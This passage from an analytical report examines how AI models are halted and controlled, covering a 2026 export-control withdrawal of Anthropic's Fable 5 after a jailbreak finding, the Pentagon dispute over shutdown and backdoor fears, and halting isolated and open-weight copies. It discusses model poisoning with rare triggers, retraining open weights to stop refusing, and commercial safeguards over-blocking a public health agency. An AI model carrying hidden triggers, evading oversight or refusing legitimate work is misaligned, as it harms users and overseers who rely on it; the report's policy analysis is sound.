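| Completion of running work | After the first failed request | Unknown |

The detection time is an upper limit because Amazon hasn't published when its researchers found the jailbreak. It also depends on whose judgment counts. Anthropic learned of the finding before the government did and could have acted immediately, but it didn't think the finding called for a halt. Nobody has reported harm from the jailbreak, so the timing starts from a researcher's finding rather than from an attack.

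The split of the last few hours is approximate, because Anthropic may have started changing its systems before or after it posted the notice. But a routing change should take tens of minutes, and 69 minutes is only a little more than that. Anthropic probably spent most of the other three and a half hours reading the letter, deciding how to comply and preparing to tell customers.

The first request failed 4 hours 38 minutes after the letter and more than a day after Amazon's warning. If the models could have been switched off instantly, the halt would have come only those 4 hours 38 minutes sooner. If Anthropic had met the 90-minute deadline, the models would have been down about seven and a half hours sooner, almost entirely because the argument would have been skipped. When both sides agree on the danger, a halt within an hour or two of the first call seems realistic, at least on Anthropic's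 own service.

### Mythos returns first

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington on Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled with the controls still in place. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no company can build. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a more realistic goal, a way to judge which jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

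On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. The permission also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations, according to Reddie (2026).

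Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could check a list of known organizations one by one, which it couldn't do with Fable's users. Commerce also exempted the foreign staff, so a listed company no longer had to sort its employees by nationality. The need to do so had made a partial service impossible on 12 June.

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says it trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Since weaker models could already do what the report described, users probably lost some convenience for little extra safety, although the change helped end the dispute.

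### The commitments

When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June, it also published four commitments to the government:

1. Before releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.

2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

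3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's own tests.

4. It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these lets the government shut down a model directly or requires Anthropic to withdraw one within a set time. They should mainly speed up detection and make officials less likely to learn about a jailbreak from another company's chief executive.

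Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

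Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, because other models could produce the same results. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the June withdrawal, or at least given the two sides a more definite basis for their argument on Friday afternoon. But Anthropic and its partners would score jailbreaks in their own products, so the government would need a way to challenge a low score.

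The commitments may not have been conditions for lifting the controls. In the notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the decision on his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would now fall into the wrong hands, and didn't make it depend on any continuing promise. Commerce could still send another letter if it thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

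### Switching Fable 5 back on

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as quickly as possible. Through 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly usage allowance. When Anthropic announced the restoration, Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of US organizations, and the company was negotiating with the government about access for the rest of the Glasswing partners.

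GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot on 1 July at 8:32 p.m., according to a copy of the post in TraeAI (2026), which omits the time zone. Notion closed its incident at 22:08 UTC that day, 18 days and 19 hours after its first notice. Netlify had marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable 5 remained unavailable everywhere for more than two weeks after that.

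## Copies the developer cannot switch off

In June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it either ran the model itself or could ask a cloud company to stop it. A developer can't send a command to the machines running its model if they are on a classified government network, in a customer's data center with no connection to the outside world (an "air-gapped" site), or owned by someone who downloaded published weights. It also may not know who is using the model or for what.

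Somebody can still stop each of these copies:

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classified government network | The agency, or the contractor or cloud company that hosts the model | Refuse to supply the next version |
| Isolated data center | Whoever operates the site | Refuse updates and support |
| Any machine with published weights | The owner or operator of that machine | Stop its own service and keep later versions private |

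### What the Pentagon was afraid of

The best public evidence about such copies comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. It gets them through Anthropic's partners. One is the defense technology company Palantir, which hosts Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

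In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems.

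Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes it at length. Michael wrote that if Anthropic felt the military had crossed one of its red lines, it could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden backdoors and that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

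Two episodes had added to his suspicion. In the first, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. In the second, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line.

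Anthropic showed in June that it could cut off every customer in one evening, so the fear of a sudden shutdown would have been well founded for a model on its own servers. Claude Gov was different because of where its weights were stored and who could access them.

### Anthropic's sworn account

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in sworn declarations to the court that Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further role in deployment. They said the company can't access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see what the military asks it.

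Anthropic also can't quietly change a deployed Claude model through an ordinary software update. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon first test the new model and decide whether to approve it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic may respond to their feedback, but it doesn't run or supervise the tests.

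Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block an answer. The two red lines exist only in the contract. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and might never have found out.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model's safeguards blocked some of its requests. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The refusals still show that Anthropic's commercial safeguards could affect a government customer. The company had no comparable control over Claude Gov after deployment.

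Anthropic repeated its account in an April filing to a federal appeals court in Washington (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). The company benefits from saying it has no off switch, but it made these statements under oath, and the government had the machines and a strong motive to disprove them.

### What the government conceded

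The government gave up most of the shutdown argument within a month. At a hearing in San Francisco on 24 March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude once the model was on government systems. S&P Global reported that he also conceded the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way.

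Michael's statements changed over the same days. On 17 March he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his 24 March declaration, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Later the government told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and it never claimed that the audit had found any tampering.

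The remaining concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by training it to misbehave in a situation the Pentagon wouldn't think to test. This is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model will receive and could miss a fault with a rare trigger. But any AI supplier could poison a model this way, and the Pentagon can protect itself by keeping the old version until it trusts the new one.

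### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress allows only the appeals court in Washington to review exclusions under one of them.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US district court | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
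| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Does the risk require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to deployed models. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not an open argument over contract terms.

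She also found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. He is unlikely to have expected sabotage from a company he was close to signing a contract with.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so it could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps.

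The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he made the same point in May, when he told Anthropic's lawyer that AI would be totally different three months later.

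Katsas has a point about the pace of change. A military that can't get new models will soon have an outdated one, so the company that makes the next version has influence over its customer. But this influence is much weaker than the ability to switch a model off. If Anthropic refused to supply the next Claude, the current one would keep working while the Pentagon found a replacement.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because the law lists "manipulate" with verbs like "sabotage", the word means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and a restriction stated openly in a contract is neither. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the defense secretary's terms or risk the same label. The majority's reading does seem very broad, since every AI developer shapes its models through training.

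The two courts disagreed much more about the law than about the technology. Neither concluded that Anthropic could remotely shut down a copy on a classified network.

The 25 September ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in place for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

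### The Pentagon's phase-out

While the lawyers argued over whether Anthropic could halt Claude, the Pentagon, as a customer, was ending its own use of the model. On 5 March its chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The ban also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Some civilian agencies moved much faster after Trump's order:

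| Organization | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February, the day of the order |
| General Services Administration | Announced an immediate suspension of Anthropic's models on USAi, a service for federal agencies | 27 February |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude | 3 March |
| Treasury | Made Anthropic's models unavailable in its systems | By the end of the following week |
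| Pentagon | Ordered removal from all systems | Within 180 days |

An agency that uses Claude mainly as an office assistant can block it and let staff find another tool. But on the Pentagon's classified networks, Claude was for some time the only large language model publicly known to be in use, and people had built routines around it.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. The harder part was that staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, and the replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system "takes months and months and months".

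The heaviest users of Claude had the most to relearn, because they knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look, and the new model would make different mistakes. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the replacement's. This put the quality of analysis at risk, but not directly the control of weapons, because Claude on these networks worked more like a chatbot and, as Kahn described it, had no connection to systems that act in the physical world.

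The same copy can be halted in minutes or over months, depending on whether the work has to continue. If the Pentagon had believed that Claude was about to sabotage an operation, the hosts could have unloaded the model within minutes, leaving staff without it. The Pentagon instead chose a halt that took months and kept the work going, which makes the sabotage claim less convincing. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it.

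The court cases only partly affected the timetable. In March, Lin suspended Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In April, the appeals court refused to pause the other designation. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon finished the phase-out on time. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, during the phase-out.

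A government that wants to be able to drop a model quickly should prepare in advance, for example by approving a second model for the same network and having staff use it occasionally. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, but replacing a tool takes much longer than signing a contract.

### Gemini in an isolated data center

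Businesses and governments can buy a similar arrangement. Google sells its Gemini models for use on Google Distributed Cloud, a set of machines and software that a customer can install in its own building. One version is air-gapped, meaning it works without any connection to Google or the internet. It suits customers such as intelligence agencies, or banks whose rules forbid sending data outside.

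Without a connection to the site, Google can't change or stop Gemini remotely. The site's operator has to bring in and install any update, and can also shut down the service or the machines. The operator may be the customer, a contractor or Google itself, so Google can't necessarily shut down a site that runs its product. If Google's own staff run the site, they can technically stop Gemini there, but the customer controls the building and could make them leave.

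If Google found a dangerous fault in a Gemini version and withdrew it everywhere else, it would still have to ask each customer running an isolated copy to halt it. A bank would probably agree the same day, but an intelligence agency in the middle of an operation might not. Google would have no independent way to check whether the agency had halted its copy.

A supplier could keep slow control over a copy with an expiring license, like the one proposed for chips. If the supplier stopped renewing a 90-day license, the copy would stop working within 90 days, even without a connection. But this would create the dependence the Pentagon feared, and a military customer would probably refuse it.

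Isolation does have one advantage for halting, which is that the supplier knows where the weights are and who operates them. The operator has a contract with the supplier and usually has no right to pass the weights on. Google would know which customers to contact to stop every isolated copy of Gemini, though it would need their cooperation.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has a complete list of where copies are running. The Chinese company Moonshot AI can switch off its own service for Kimi K2.7 Code, but not the copy that GitHub and Microsoft run, and other companies can download the weights and sell access to the model. If one host halts its copy, a gateway with a fallback can redirect users' requests to a copy on another host.

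| | Gemini at an isolated site | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who may run a copy | Customers under contract | Anyone with the file and enough chips |
| Does the developer know where the copies are? | Yes | Only some of them |
| How a new version arrives | The operator installs it | Each host decides whether to switch |
| What a complete halt requires | Every operator's cooperation | Every host and private user to stop |

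A developer can take down the files of a model it has published, and so can the website that distributes them. This stops new downloads from that site, but it doesn't affect copies people already have, and anyone who has one can publish it again. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The developer's safety filters may not come with the weights, because they are often separate programs that a host can leave out. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

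Once a model's weights are published, an order to the developer, like the export-control letter that Anthropic received, would accomplish little. A government would get further by pressing the companies that host the model. The largest open-weight models need servers with several expensive chips, so hosting companies probably handle much of their use. If ten companies hosted a model and a government persuaded the seven biggest to drop it, most users would notice that day. But the other three could buy more chips and take on those customers, particularly if they were in countries that didn't cooperate. Pressure on hosts also wouldn't stop people from running small models on their own laptops.

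Open weights also protect users from a sudden loss like the one customers suffered in June. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry about a developer's change of policy or a letter from the Commerce Department. For a model with modest abilities, this is a real benefit at little risk. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer has a good reason not to publish the weights at all, because the developer couldn't switch off the copies afterwards.

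California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping all models, including modified versions, that were "controlled by a developer". A developer that had published its weights would have had to be able to switch off its own copies, but not copies held by others.

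If California's SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, it would in effect have banned publishing open-weight models, because their developers could not have complied. The bill dealt with some of the copies outside developers' control by also requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines that certain big customers used to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.
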